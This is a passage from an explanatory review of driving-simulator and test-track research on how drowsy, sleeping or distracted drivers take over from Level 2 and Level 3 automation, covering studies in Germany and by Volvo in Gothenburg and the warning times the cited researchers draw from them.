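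UDV also concludes that a Level 3 drive should not exceed 15 minutes if the driver has nothing to do. That limit suits people who are short of sleep. Rested drivers were only slightly tired after 15 minutes, and half of them took about 35 minutes to become moderately tired.

### Drowsy drivers on a motorway

Weinbeer and colleagues studied drowsiness in real traffic. Thirty-one Audi employees, who had drunk no coffee for five hours, rode along the A9 motorway in a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle while relaxing music played. Two observers in the back seat rated their drowsiness. Of the 30 people they could assess, 19 became extremely drowsy after an average of 42 minutes, closing their eyes for at least four seconds or falling asleep.

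Nine participants received takeover requests when alert, then drowsy, then extremely drowsy. They put their hands on the wheel after 1.74, 1.49 and 1.49 s respectively, and the differences were not significant. A control group that was already drowsy at its first request was no slower than those who had practised while alert, so practice probably doesn't explain the result.

Drowsiness does not seem to delay the movement to the wheel, which may be almost a reflex. The experiment could not show whether drowsiness affects how people then drive, because the wheel and pedals were dummies. Participants reacted to brake lights on three small displays and could not swerve or crash. Weinbeer and colleagues cite a simulator experiment in which drowsiness affected sideways acceleration but not response time or minimum time to collision. Drowsy drivers may therefore respond as quickly as alert drivers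 but steer worse, as did the drivers in the email and video experiment.

### Is a distracted driver better than a drowsy one?

In 2016, Feldhütter and colleagues had 42 people take an hour-long automated drive in a fixed simulator in Munich. Half the drivers had a mean age of 26, and the other half had a mean age of 66. Twenty had nothing to do, while the other 22 could keep themselves awake by using their own phones and laptops, watching videos, playing games or reading magazines. Most of the 22 began within half a minute. On average, the group spent 41 minutes on activities that occupied their eyes and hands, and 3.4 minutes doing nothing.

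After 60 minutes, a stationary car suddenly appeared 200 m ahead, with a time budget of 6 s and empty lanes alongside. Drivers with activities and idle drivers did not differ significantly in takeover time or minimum time to collision. However, the drivers with activities braked significantly harder, and only 4 of 15 checked a mirror before changing lanes, compared with 11 of 18 idle drivers. One driver from the activity group hit the car. With so few drivers, the difference in mirror checks could be partly chance, but it is consistent with the earlier evidence that distracted drivers act before they know what is around them.

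The experiment does not establish that an hour of boredom is harmless, because the idle drivers were not at their sleepiest when the request came. Their average eyelid closure peaked after 35 minutes and had fallen back to roughly its starting level by the end. Individuals differed greatly, with nine never exceeding 7.5% and three going above 25% at some point. A request at a fixed time mostly comes between people's drowsy spells, so the experiment could not show how the drowsiest drivers would have coped. The three participants whose eyes were closed when the request sounded were slightly slower and came slightly closer to the obstacle, but they are too few to establish anything.

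There is fairly good evidence that activities help drivers stay awake. The activity group had fewer long blinks, and Weinbeer and colleagues describe another simulator experiment in which drowsiness rose in idle drivers but stayed constant in those doing a quiz. It also rose in manual drivers, so a dull road can be enough to make people drowsy. Loew, Kurpiers and colleagues also consider such activities promising in *Impact of free-choice non-driving related activities on driver fatigue and performance*. However, activities don't always work, since one person in Munich fell asleep despite the entertainment.

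No one has convincingly shown that the extra alertness leads to a safer takeover. Vogelpohl and colleagues suggest distractions that the car can control, but they did not test any. The argument for them is mainly that distraction is a smaller risk than sleep. Even a handheld device delays the average driver by only about a second, while a driver who has fallen asleep may need many seconds and still drive poorly afterwards. A rested driver gains little from a task on a ten-minute drive and may miss a mirror check because of it, but on an hour-long drive, a mounted screen that goes blank at the takeover request seems worth that risk.

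### What an hour in the laboratory leaves out

In Braunschweig, rested drivers needed about 35 minutes without interruption to become moderately tired, about as long as a typical takeover experiment lasts. Many experiments therefore end, or rouse drivers with another takeover request, just as drowsiness sets in. Longer sessions help only if the researchers trigger the request when the driver is drowsy, as Vogelpohl and Weinbeer did, instead of at a set time.

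UDV points out that its participants had lost sleep on only one night, whereas shift workers and lorry drivers often build up a sleep deficit over many days. These drivers might become drowsy sooner and respond more slowly.

In *Misuse or abuse of automation?* (2023), Wörle and Metz had 30 people use a simulated Level 3 car on six drives of 30 to 90 minutes to see how behaviour changes with repeated use. The instructions quoted the German law requiring drivers to remain alert enough to take over. About half of the participants slept anyway, which surprised the researchers. The conditions made sleep more likely, since two of the drives were deliberately dull and one of those began at six in the morning after a night of no more than four hours' sleep. But most of those who said they would sleep in a real Level 3 car knew that it was forbidden. In interviews, most said they would do so only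 in certain circumstances and after gaining some experience with the system.

The safety of the simulator does not seem to be the only reason drivers fall asleep. In an older experiment that Wörle and Metz cite, 8 of 30 people fell asleep while using Level 3 automation on a test track.

### Thirty seconds to wake up and drive

*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) and *Strategic naps in automated driving* describe what happens when drivers are allowed to sleep and then have to take over. Twenty-four people aged 22 to 66 came to the Würzburg Institute for Traffic Sciences (WIVW) on three evenings, after about four hours of sleep the night before. A car that allows its driver to sleep and stops by itself if nobody responds is closer to Level 4 than to Level 3, but the experiment also shows what a Level 3 driver who dozes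 off against the rules would face.

When the driver switched the automation on, the backrest reclined to 45 degrees. The researchers asked participants to sleep and let the car drive for 20, 40 or 60 minutes. Then the backrest rose, a tone sounded, and a voice announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. The tone repeated every five seconds and became continuous for the last five. If the driver did not press a button on the steering wheel within the 30 seconds, the car stopped. The takeover was easy, on a straight country road without traffic. Afterwards, participants drove through a town for five to ten minutes. For comparison, each participant also took over once after staying awake and listening to a podcast for five minutes.

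In the 72 drives with a chance to sleep, EEG showed that the takeover request woke people from light sleep 10 times, from stable sleep 34 times and from deep sleep 3 times. They were already awake in 20 drives, and the signal was too noisy to tell in 5. The request woke every participant at least once.

On average, participants pressed the button 16.4 s after the request began, with a standard deviation of 6.4 s. This is not comparable with the two or three seconds in Braunschweig, because the seat first had to rise and drivers had 30 s. But a driver two standard deviations slower than average would take 29.2 s, leaving only 0.8 s.

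Takeover times rose with the length of the nap, but sleepiness and driving errors did not. Sleep stages predicted these better. Drivers made more errors in town after waking from stable or deep sleep, and when deep sleep had made up more of the nap. Airlines limit pilots' naps to 40 minutes to keep them out of deep sleep, but Tomzig and colleagues conclude that such a limit would not suit cars. A tired person can reach stable sleep within a short nap, so the length of the nap doesn't reliably show how groggy the driver will be.

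Oddly, takeovers were slowest after light sleep. After stable or deep sleep, they were only slightly slower than when drivers had been awake, and the difference was not significant. The slower takeovers after light sleep could be due to chance, since there were only ten awakenings from it. Tomzig and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call the arousal paradox.

### The arousal paradox

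Arousal is how activated a person is, from deep sleep at one end to excitement or panic at the other. Some theories treat it as a single state of the whole body, in which case a sleepy brain should go with a slow heart. In the WIVW experiment, it went with a fast one:

| Average, by the driver's state just before the request | Awake | Light sleep | Stable or deep sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta waves during the takeover (µV²/Hz) | 35 | 42 | 64 |
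| Beta waves in the first 30 s of manual driving (µV²/Hz) | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Heart rate in the first 30 s of manual driving (beats per minute) | 91 | 89 | 104 |

After stable or deep sleep, drivers had significantly more of the slow brain waves typical of sleep, but also more fast waves and a higher heart rate. None of the differences after light sleep was significant. Across repeated drives by the same person, a faster heart rate went with stronger delta waves (correlation 0.38) and with feeling sleepier (0.36).

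Tomzig and colleagues suspect that stress is the cause. People who have just been woken notice that they can't think clearly while a voice tells them to drive within seconds, and their bodies release adrenaline. The stress might also make them press the button in a hurry, which would explain why drivers woken from deeper sleep took over faster than expected and then drove worse. If so, a quick response from someone who has just woken doesn't show that they are ready to drive.

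The experiment can't confirm the stress explanation, because everyone who woke up had to drive. The researchers also could not control who slept deeply, so the drives with deep sleep may have differed in other ways, and movement during the takeover may have disturbed the EEG. The finding that the deeper sleepers made more errors does not depend on this explanation. It probably understates the problem, because the drivers who had been awake were also short of sleep.

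The differences in brain waves and heart rate were no longer significant 30 to 60 s after the takeover. The errors accumulated over several minutes of driving, so a driver may not have recovered even when their brain waves look normal again.

### Does any warning time make sleep acceptable?

Fifteen seconds after waking is clearly too soon for a driver to take over. In *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021) woke 31 people from stable sleep in a moving simulator and compared their driving with how they drove when alert. They made more errors in the takeover 15 s after waking and kept their lane much worse for three minutes. They also drove more slowly, and their speed was less steady for at least ten minutes.

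Wörle, Metz and colleagues, in *Differential effects of driver sleepiness and sleep inertia on driving behavior*, found that sleepy drivers who had not napped drove worse in some ways than those who had. Lane keeping recovered quickly after a nap but did not recover in drivers who stayed awake and sleepy. Only the drivers who had napped slowed down to compensate. A nap may therefore help a tired driver who has time to recover from it before taking over.

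Given 30 s, drivers tested at WIVW could take over on an empty road, but they made more errors after sleep that was deeper than light sleep. *Resync* (2021) summarises Wörle's earlier experiments as showing that 60 s should be enough for a takeover after sleep, although reactions were still about three seconds slower. This supports 60 s as enough time to regain control, but doesn't show that people can drive normally by then.

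People take even longer when they are not rushed. In *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode*, Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues (2025) let nine people wake up at their own pace on 33 simulated drives. They switched to manual driving after an average of 1.5 minutes, and the slowest took about 3.5 minutes. As in Southampton, participants chose when to take over, so these times may be longer than they needed. They may also have felt ready before they were.

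None of these warning times would make sleep acceptable in a Level 3 car. At 120 km/h, a 60 s warning has to come two kilometres before the hazard. A car can give that much warning of a mapped exit or known roadworks, but its sensors cannot detect a lorry that has just shed its load from that far away. A Level 4 car does not depend on the driver, so it can wait for the driver to wake up. Tomzig and colleagues recommend waking people well before they have to drive, and if possible not from stable or deep sleep. Under aviation guidelines, pilots stay off duty for 15 to 20 minutes after a nap. In 2011, an Air Canada first officer returned to the controls less than a minute after waking, and seven passengers were injured in the incident that followed. Investigators named sleep inertia as the main cause.

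## The Gothenburg test-track experiments: when drivers crash and when they do not

On a test track near Gothenburg, researchers at Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology found that a driver can be awake and looking straight at an obstacle and still drive into it. The drivers in the experiment were supervising a Level 2 system that had driven almost perfectly for half an hour. When members of the same research group repeated the scenario with a Level 3 system that issued a takeover request before the obstacle came into view, nobody crashed.

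### An obstacle behind the car in front

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 106 Volvo employees supervise a car that steered and controlled its own speed. It followed a robot-controlled lead car along a rural road at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. After 30 minutes, the lead car suddenly left the lane, revealing either a balloon car or a full garbage bag about 3 s ahead.

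Three seconds is enough for an alert driver to avoid the obstacle at this speed. According to the stopping formula in the first section, a driver who brakes at 8 m/s² has 1.8 s to reach full braking. Drivers could also steer into the next lane, which was free. They could also have seen the obstacle earlier, because it was visible from a crest about 11 s away until the car in front hid it about three seconds later.

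In the first of three experiments, the researchers told 30 people only that the car could drive itself and that they should supervise it with their hands off the wheel. The car braked for the obstacle by itself, so nobody could crash. Only one person steered before the car braked. Eleven of the 30 had taken their eyes off the road for more than 8 s at a time during the drive, in one case for almost 40 s, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

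In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. The researchers tried to keep these drivers engaged. The 16 people in the second experiment read a two-page manual about the system's limits and received a reminder if they looked away for more than 3.4 s at a time. The 60 people in the third also attended a half-hour class, usually days before the drive. The class covered the problem they would face, an object in the road that the system does not detect and the driver has to avoid. Half of them had to keep their hands on the wheel and received a reminder if they let go for 5 s.

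| Experiment | Obstacle | Hands on the wheel required | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Garbage bag | No | 5 of 16 |
| Third | Garbage bag | No | 4 of 15 |
| Third | Garbage bag | Yes | 4 of 15 |
| Third | Balloon car | No | 3 of 15 |
| Third | Balloon car | Yes | 5 of 15 |

The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. The differences between the five groups were not significant.

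In the second experiment, the car mistakenly drifted into the next lane fifteen minutes before the garbage bag appeared, and 6 of the 16 drivers did nothing. The car steered back by itself after 8 to 18 s, which may have reassured them that it would correct its own errors.

### Expecting the car to act

Most of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. One had been about to steer but then thought the car would go around the bag. In the third experiment, 11 of the 16 drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at an average of 6.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the others rated theirs at 3.8. Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers who crashed saw the obstacle but wrongly predicted what the car would do. Half an hour of faultless driving seems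 to have influenced their expectations more than the class did.

The interviews are weaker evidence than the crashes because they took place afterwards, when drivers had a reason to explain hitting the balloon car by saying they had trusted the automation, or steering around it by saying they had not. Some drivers also said that hitting the target on a test track would probably not have been dangerous, and two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment had deliberately not intervened. The share of drivers who would crash on a real road could therefore be well below 28%.

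Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, timed the reactions of the same 76 drivers from video, so the timings don't depend on what the drivers said later. They noted when each driver first looked surprised, for instance by stretching to see further down the road, and when each one touched the wheel and began to steer. The typical driver showed surprise about 7.5 s before reaching the obstacle, so most had noticed something unusual long before they had to act. But about a third of those who crashed never put a hand on the wheel, and almost half never began to steer.

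All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust. Drivers with high trust typically began to steer 1.1 s before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.9 s for those with low trust. High trust can't fully explain the crashes, since 25 of the 46 avoided the obstacle. Those 25 tended to look surprised sooner than those who crashed, though this difference was not significant after a correction for the number of tests.

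Pipkorn and colleagues suggest people act when an obstacle's image grows faster than they expected. A driver who believes the car is about to brake expects the growth to stop, and so tolerates more of it before acting. This would also explain the result of an experiment they cite, in which adaptive cruise control failed without warning as the car ahead braked. Drivers using it braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, which never responds to other cars. The Gothenburg experiments did not test the theory directly.

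In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019), Tivesten and others in the group looked for warning signs in the half hour before the obstacle, using data from 54 of the drivers. Three patterns were associated with crashing: looking at the road too little, staring fixedly at the middle of it, and responding slowly to reminders. Looking at the road too little was the most common, occurring in 70% of the drivers who crashed. A monitoring system that only checks whether the driver is facing forwards would therefore miss some drivers at risk, and might count the fixed stare as a good sign.

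*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator experiment with a different Level 2 system, also found late responses. Drivers with their hands off the wheel made their first relevant manoeuvre later than manual drivers, and with a shorter time to collision. Most manual drivers had acted before the hazard fully developed.

### Hands on the wheel

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not help. In the third experiment, 9 of the 30 drivers with the requirement crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 without it. Drivers with the requirement typically began to steer 1.3 s before the obstacle and the others 1.6 s before it, but the difference was not significant. Holding the wheel saves the time needed to reach for it, but that does not help a driver who is waiting for the car to act.

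With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in crash rates runs from roughly 16 percentage points lower with the requirement to 29 points higher. The experiment is strong evidence that the requirement does not solve the problem, but weaker evidence that it has no effect.

The result also applies only to resting the hands on the wheel while an obstacle lies ahead. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that a driver holding the wheel may counter-steer by reflex if the system suddenly turns the wrong way. They cite an experiment in which more drivers corrected a silent drift out of the lane when the system made them hold the wheel after they had ignored visual reminders. Keeping both hands on the wheel also prevents drivers from holding a phone.

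### The same obstacle with a takeover request

Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) repeated the scenario on the same track with the balloon car for *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*. They analysed data from 48 drivers, who were again Volvo employees, aged 22 to 56, and had never taken part in a similar study. Thirty-three of them rode in a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle that seemed to have Level 3 automation, and could read, write or use a phone or tablet. The car issued a takeover request 9 s before the obstacle for 17 drivers and 18 s before it for 16. The other 15 steered manually with adaptive cruise control on and received no warning.

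The researchers chose 9 s because drivers in an earlier study with a similar car had needed up to 6 s to switch the automation off, and the obstacle would be 3 s away when the car in front revealed it. A driver who took no more than 6 s would therefore be driving manually before the obstacle appeared.

The request was a tone and a message on the instrument display, with a bar that shrank to nothing in 6 s. To take over, drivers had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 s. Unlike in many simulator experiments, braking or steering did not switch the automation off.

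| Average time after the request | Request at 9 s | Request at 18 s |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the instrument display | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| Hand on the wheel | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
| First look at the road | 3.4 s | 2.9 s |
| Automation switched off | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Eyes on the road for good | 5.7 s | 9.3 s |

Most drivers looked at the display first, then put a hand on the wheel or stopped what they were doing. Six of the 33 switched the automation off before looking at the road. The extra 9 s of warning made almost no difference to any step except the last. Drivers with the early request still looked away from the road from time to time, for instance to put a phone away or check that the automation was off.

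McDonald and colleagues estimate that drivers take 0.27 s longer to take over for each extra second of budget, which predicts that the drivers with the early request would switch the automation off 2.4 s later. The difference was about 0.6 s, and its 95% interval (from 0.6 s earlier to 1.8 s later) excludes the prediction. In most of the experiments behind that estimate, drivers could see the hazard when the request came and could take over by steering or braking, so they could wait until the hazard was closer. In Gothenburg, drivers could not yet see the hazard, so they responded to the request and to a countdown that was the same in both groups.

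Nobody in any group crashed, and nobody had to brake hard.

| | Adaptive cruise control | Request at 9 s | Request at 18 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| Noticed the obstacle before the car in front moved aside | 15 | 6 | 12 |
| Braked before the car in front moved aside | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| From the front car's first movement to first steering | 0.47 s | 0.75 s | 0.65 s |
| Time left to the obstacle at first steering | 2.8 s | 2.5 s | 3.2 s |
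| Mean peak sideways acceleration | 2.1 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |

(One passage in the paper attributes the early braking to the 9 s group. The labels there are probably swapped, because the abstract, the discussion and the speed data all point to the 18 s group.)

Drivers with the early request steered with the most time to spare because many had already slowed down, even though they took slightly longer than the cruise-control drivers to respond to the movement of the car in front. Drivers with the late request began to steer with about 0.3 s less to spare than the cruise-control drivers, and their peak sideways acceleration was about 1.2 times as high. The difference in peak acceleration was much larger in the 2013 BMW experiment.

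### Getting ready before the hazard appears

In the BMW experiment, the request sounded at the moment the crash came into view, so the drivers using automation were still looking up and reaching for the wheel when the manual drivers could already act. Pipkorn (2022) argues in her doctoral thesis, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, that this preparation time is at least part of the automation effect in such experiments. If the request comes before the conflict onset, drivers can prepare first and face the hazard nearly as ready as someone who has been driving all along.

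The argument can be put as a simple formula. Let *p* be the time a driver needs to prepare and *h* the head start, meaning the time from the request until the hazard appears. The driver's delay compared with someone who is already driving is

*p* − *h* if *p* is greater than *h*, and otherwise zero.

In the BMW experiment, *h* was zero, so all of the preparation time counted as delay. In Gothenburg, *h* was about 6 s with the late request and 15 s with the early one. The average driver needed 4 to 5 s and so had no delay in either case. (The formula is a little too pessimistic for short head starts, because people can study a hazard while they reach for the wheel.)

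Three people, however, took 10 s or more to switch the automation off. Two failed at first because they pressed the buttons too briefly or missed them. The third had both feet up on the seat and was busy with a phone and a notebook. With a head start of 6 s, a driver who needs 10 s is not ready until 4 s after the obstacle appears, which is 1 s after the car reaches it.

All three were in the group with 18 s of warning. If slow responses are equally likely in both groups, the chance of that is about one in ten. Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge that with the late request these drivers would probably have responded too late or even crashed. The experiment therefore supports a request at 18 s much better than one at 9 s. A driver who needs 10 s to be ready by the time the obstacle appears would need the request 13 s before the car reaches it.

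### Other explanations for the missing crashes

Crashes occurred for 21 of 76 Level 2 drivers and none of 33 Level 3 drivers, a difference much too large to be plausibly due to chance. But with only 33 Level 3 drivers, the true crash rate after a takeover request in this scenario could still be as high as about 9% at the 95% confidence level, or 16% for the 9 s request alone.

The 15 drivers with adaptive cruise control avoided the obstacle without a takeover request, so the request can't be the only thing that prevented crashes. They had been steering all along and had no reason to think the car would steer around anything. The drivers who had switched the automation off were in the same position. All but one of the 48 said afterwards that they had understood they needed to act. Only the Level 2 drivers could believe that the car was driving. This fits Victor and colleagues' account well,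 and it explains why people who were free to ignore the road did better than people who had been told to watch it. Nobody has tested whether a warning alone, without a full handover, would have prevented the Level 2 crashes.

Several features of the experiment may have made the takeovers easier than they would be on a road:

- Participants had practised switching the automation on and off several times, and the researchers had told them to be ready for a request at any moment. A manufacturer would say the same to its customers, but half an hour later the instruction is fresher than it would be after months of uneventful use.
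- All of them worked for Volvo. So did the Level 2 drivers, which makes the comparison between the two experiments fairer but says little about the general public. Victor and colleagues had asked their participants to keep the obstacle secret from colleagues, and some may not have done so.
- There was no other traffic, so nobody had to look for a gap before steering into the next lane.

The balloon car is less of a problem. Some drivers may have tried less hard to avoid a soft target, but that would have increased the number of crashes.

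The glimpse of the obstacle from the crest matters more. Drivers given the early request got this glimpse about 7 s after the request, when most had switched the automation off and looked up, and 12 of the 16 noticed the obstacle. The other group got it about 2 s before their request, while they were still free to look at their phones, and only 6 of the 17 noticed the obstacle. Much of the benefit of the early request, including its effect on braking, therefore probably came from a view that this road happened to offer. On a flat road behind a lorry, 18 s of warning might have left only the slowest few drivers better prepared for the obstacle than 9 s would have.

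It is also unclear how much of the difference from the simulator results comes from the head start. The Gothenburg drivers had longer time budgets, drove at 70 km/h instead of 120, and felt real forces when they braked and steered. Their comparison group used adaptive cruise control instead of driving manually, so that everyone would follow the front car at the same distance. To isolate the head start, an experimenter would have to keep the time budget and setting the same and change only when the hazard becomes visible.

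To issue a request before the hazard appears, the car also needs information about something its driver cannot see. In this scenario, another car was blocking the view. At 70 km/h, a request 9 s ahead comes 175 m before the obstacle, and one 18 s ahead comes 350 m before it. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the vehicles ahead could send this information by radio. Without it, the car may detect a sudden obstacle no sooner than its driver could, and the request would then give the driver almost no head start.

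Even when it gives drivers some advance warning, a takeover request can draw their attention to the wrong place, because a message on the instrument display gives them something to read when they should be looking at the road. Several drivers with the late request were still looking elsewhere, or had only just looked up, when the car in front began to move, which may explain why they steered slightly later.

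### Roadworks after 4.5 and 14 minutes of automation

The group also tested whether drivers perform worse after a longer automated drive, and how well they drive once they have taken over. In *Automation aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022) had 17 Volvo employees, aged 29 to 63, steer through a narrow course of traffic cones on the same track. They first drove it twice manually, once for practice and once as a baseline. Later they drove it once after 4.5 minutes of automated driving and once after 14 minutes, in varying order. During the automated stretches they played a game on a dashboard-mounted tablet. The takeover request came 9 to 11 s before the first cone and 5 to 7 s before the car in front moved aside to reveal the course.

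| Average | Manual | After 4.5 min of automation | After 14 min of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to automation off | – | 2.9 s | 3.5 s |
| Time left to the first cone at first steering | 3.0 s | 3.4 s | 3.2 s |
| Highest speed | 65 km/h | 68 km/h | 68 km/h |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.3 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |

Nobody hit a cone. After the longer drive, people took about half a second more to switch the automation off, but much of this came from four drivers who failed at the first attempt because they let go of the two buttons before the 0.6 s were up. Without these four, the average after 14 minutes was 3.1 s. Pipkorn and colleagues think that they had become absorbed in the game and clicked the buttons out of habit, as they would to switch off cruise control. The fault lies more in the controls than in the drivers' alertness, and a manufacturer could fix it by accepting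 a short press. The three slow drivers in the obstacle experiment show that such a small fault can add several seconds.

Driving was only slightly rougher after automation. The car seems to have slowed a little while drivers felt for the accelerator, and they then sped up to catch the car in front and so entered the cones faster. Their sideways acceleration stayed far below the roughly 4 m/s² that marks an evasive manoeuvre.

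Drivers steered earlier after automated driving than in the manual baseline, but two differences between the drives make this result less impressive. In manual driving they chose their own distance to the car in front, and the researchers had asked them to follow closely, whereas the automation kept a gap of 2.5 s. Anyone who followed more closely than that would have seen the cones later. The manual baseline also always came first, so everyone had been through the course at least twice before the automated drives, and this practice could have hidden some loss of skill.

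The experiment provides little evidence about long journeys. Pipkorn and colleagues cite two simulator experiments in which people drove worse after a longer period of automated driving, with stronger sideways acceleration and more collisions or losses of control. One compared 10 minutes with an hour, and the other compared 25 minutes with 50. A third, which like theirs compared about 5 minutes with no more than 20, found no such effect. Fourteen minutes with a game to play is also too short to show much about drowsiness.

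## Takeovers on public roads

The Gothenburg group also tested a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle in ordinary traffic on the city's ring road. Every driver switched the automation off within 10 s of a takeover request, but they needed about 15 s to watch the road as much as they did in manual driving. Other researchers have compared takeovers in a simulator and on a motorway, and manufacturers have reported how fast their test drivers respond. Nobody appears to have published takeover times for customers using Level 3 cars.

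### Four requests on the Gothenburg ring road

Two articles describe the same drives. *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, 2023) reports what drivers did after a request and when, and *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2024) reports where they looked.

The 30 participants were Volvo employees with a mean age of 39, none of them directly involved in developing automated driving. They drove two laps of about 30 km among other traffic, with speed limits of 70 or 80 km/h. Twice on each lap the car drove itself for four to six minutes and then issued a takeover request, so each person received four requests in about an hour, none of which was followed by a hazard.

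While the car drove, participants could read, use a phone or do whatever else they liked, but they had to respond to requests to take over. The 2024 article compares the system to Level 4, although Level 3 is the level that requires drivers to respond to such requests. The hidden driver sat in the middle of the back seat with a second steering wheel and pedals. Participants could see this person's head and shoulders, so the researchers told them that someone was supervising the automation for safety. Knowing this may have encouraged participants to look away for longer than they would have alone.

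The request and controls resembled those in the obstacle experiment on the track, including the bar that shrank over 6 s.

In 72% of takeovers, drivers looked first at the instrument display. They then put their hands on the wheel and a foot on the accelerator and switched the automation off, in an order that varied from person to person. In about 5% of takeovers they switched it off without having looked at the road ahead. Within 10 s of the request everyone had a foot on the accelerator, but drivers had moved a foot to the brake in only 7% of takeovers. In the BMW simulator, where there was a crash ahead, most drivers braked.

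Pipkorn's thesis combines timings from the road drives with those from the obstacle and roadworks experiments on the track. On average, drivers first looked at the display after 0.7 s, had their hands on the wheel after 1.2 to 2.2 s, and switched the automation off after 2.9 to 4.1 s. (The averages of 4.4 and 5.0 s in the obstacle experiment are above this range, so Pipkorn presumably summarised the times differently in the thesis.) The slowest person took 11.6 s to switch the automation off, which must have been on the track, since nobody on the road needed more than 10 s.

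The result suggests that the minimum of ten seconds that United Nations rules normally give drivers may be enough. But with only 30 drivers, the true share who would sometimes need longer could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. All 30 had also practised beforehand.

### Why gaze mattered more than practice

Drivers were already looking at the road when 38% of the takeover requests came. Those looking at a phone or another item for a non-driving task generally reached every step later, from first looking at the display to putting a foot on the accelerator. Drivers' responses were more strongly associated with where they were looking when a request came than with how many requests they had already received.

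A driver absorbed in a phone has to stop using it, put it down and look up, even if they know the takeover procedure. But the drivers chose their own activities, so some of the difference may come from cautious people who both watched the road and responded quickly. In the Daimler experiments, researchers assigned the tasks and a handheld tablet still slowed drivers down, so the task itself probably causes at least part of the delay.

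Practice may have had little effect because participants had done most of their learning before the measurements began. They had switched the automation on and off several times at a standstill and on a short drive, and they practiced for another minute at the start of each lap.

Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (*How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*) cite two Wizard-of-Oz studies on public roads, by Dillmann and colleagues and by Rydström and colleagues, in which drivers responded faster over repeated rides. Rydström's participants took over in congested traffic in San Francisco without previous experience or training. Pipkorn thinks this lack of preparation explains why they took much longer than the drivers in Gothenburg. If so, a customer who has never tried the controls may respond more like the San Francisco drivers.

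Long experience could also slow takeovers by leading drivers to watch the road less. In Gothenburg, the typical driver watched the road for 57% of the last 30 s before the first request but only 25 to 34% before the later ones. Drivers differed so much that this drop was not statistically significant. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite a simulator study with six sessions on different days, in which people came to trust the automation more and watched the road less. Owners could thus get faster at pressing the buttons but spend more time looking away from the road, which slows them down. Four requests in an hour are too few to show which effect would be larger.

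### Fifteen seconds before drivers watch the road normally

For the 2024 article, the researchers used video to code each driver's gaze ten times a second, from 30 s before each takeover request to 30 s after it. They compared this with gaze on the same stretches of road during manual driving.

| Period or moment | Share of gaze on the road ahead |
|---|---|
| Manual driving | 75% |
| Automated driving, last 30 s before the request | 41% |
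| At the request | 37% |
| 1 s after the request | 8% |
| First 6 s after the request | 34% |
| 15 to 30 s after the request | 71% |

(The figures for periods are medians across drivers.)

During automated driving, 38% of the glances away from the road lasted longer than 2 s, compared with 2% in manual driving. The longest glance lasted about 5 minutes, nearly a whole automated stretch, compared with 3.6 s in manual driving.

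The fall from 37% to 8% means that at least three quarters of the drivers who had been watching the road looked away within a second of the request. They looked at the instrument display to find out what they needed to do. In 75% of takeovers, drivers glanced at the display at least twice in the first 6 s. Measuring only the first look at the road would miss these later glances away and make drivers appear more attentive than they were.

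Drivers typically switched off the automation after three or four seconds, then drove for about 11 seconds before their attention to the road returned to normal. At the speed limits on this route, a car covers more than 200 m in that time. Pipkorn and colleagues conclude that average takeover times make drivers seem more ready than they are.

The 15 s figure is approximate because the researchers chose the boundary by looking at a graph of the gaze data. They then checked that the period after it did not differ significantly from manual driving. Their measure also counts a useful mirror check as time away from the road ahead. The German insurers' study found a similar 12 to 15 s, but this was the time slower drivers took to first glance at the mirror and speedometer, so the two results don't directly confirm each other.

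A simulator experiment by Merat and colleagues, which the article discusses, suggests that the delay depends on what drivers were doing before the request. When requests came at fixed intervals, drivers were looking at the road about 70% of the time when the automation switched off, 5 s after the request. When a long look away triggered the request, the share was 58% at that point and reached 80% after 15 to 20 s. The Gothenburg result resembles the second case, as expected of drivers who were free to use their phones.

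The warning's design probably also matters. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest showing the message on a head-up display, which projects it into the driver's view of the road. They acknowledge that a driver could still read the message without taking in the traffic beyond the display. A spoken instruction might avoid this, but they did not test one for the takeover request.

Drivers' steering does not necessarily suffer when their attention recovers slowly. Pipkorn cites studies on German motorways and in San Francisco where lane position and steering soon returned to the level of manual driving. Those takeovers were calm, however, and a driver can keep a car in its lane for ten seconds without noticing that the traffic ahead has stopped.

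In November 2024, Bazilinskyy and colleagues took eight Dutch driving assessors, who train driving examiners, through real traffic jams. The assessors sat in the back of a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road on a screen. They received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests to take over, and also took over 43 times without one. They kept watching the traffic throughout, but the instructions had made monitoring their primary task and asked them to describe aloud what they observed. The experiment is therefore poor evidence for the researchers' conclusion that safe use of a Level 3 system requires active monitoring. It does show that experts can find many reasons to take over before receiving a request.

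### The same takeovers in a simulator and on a motorway

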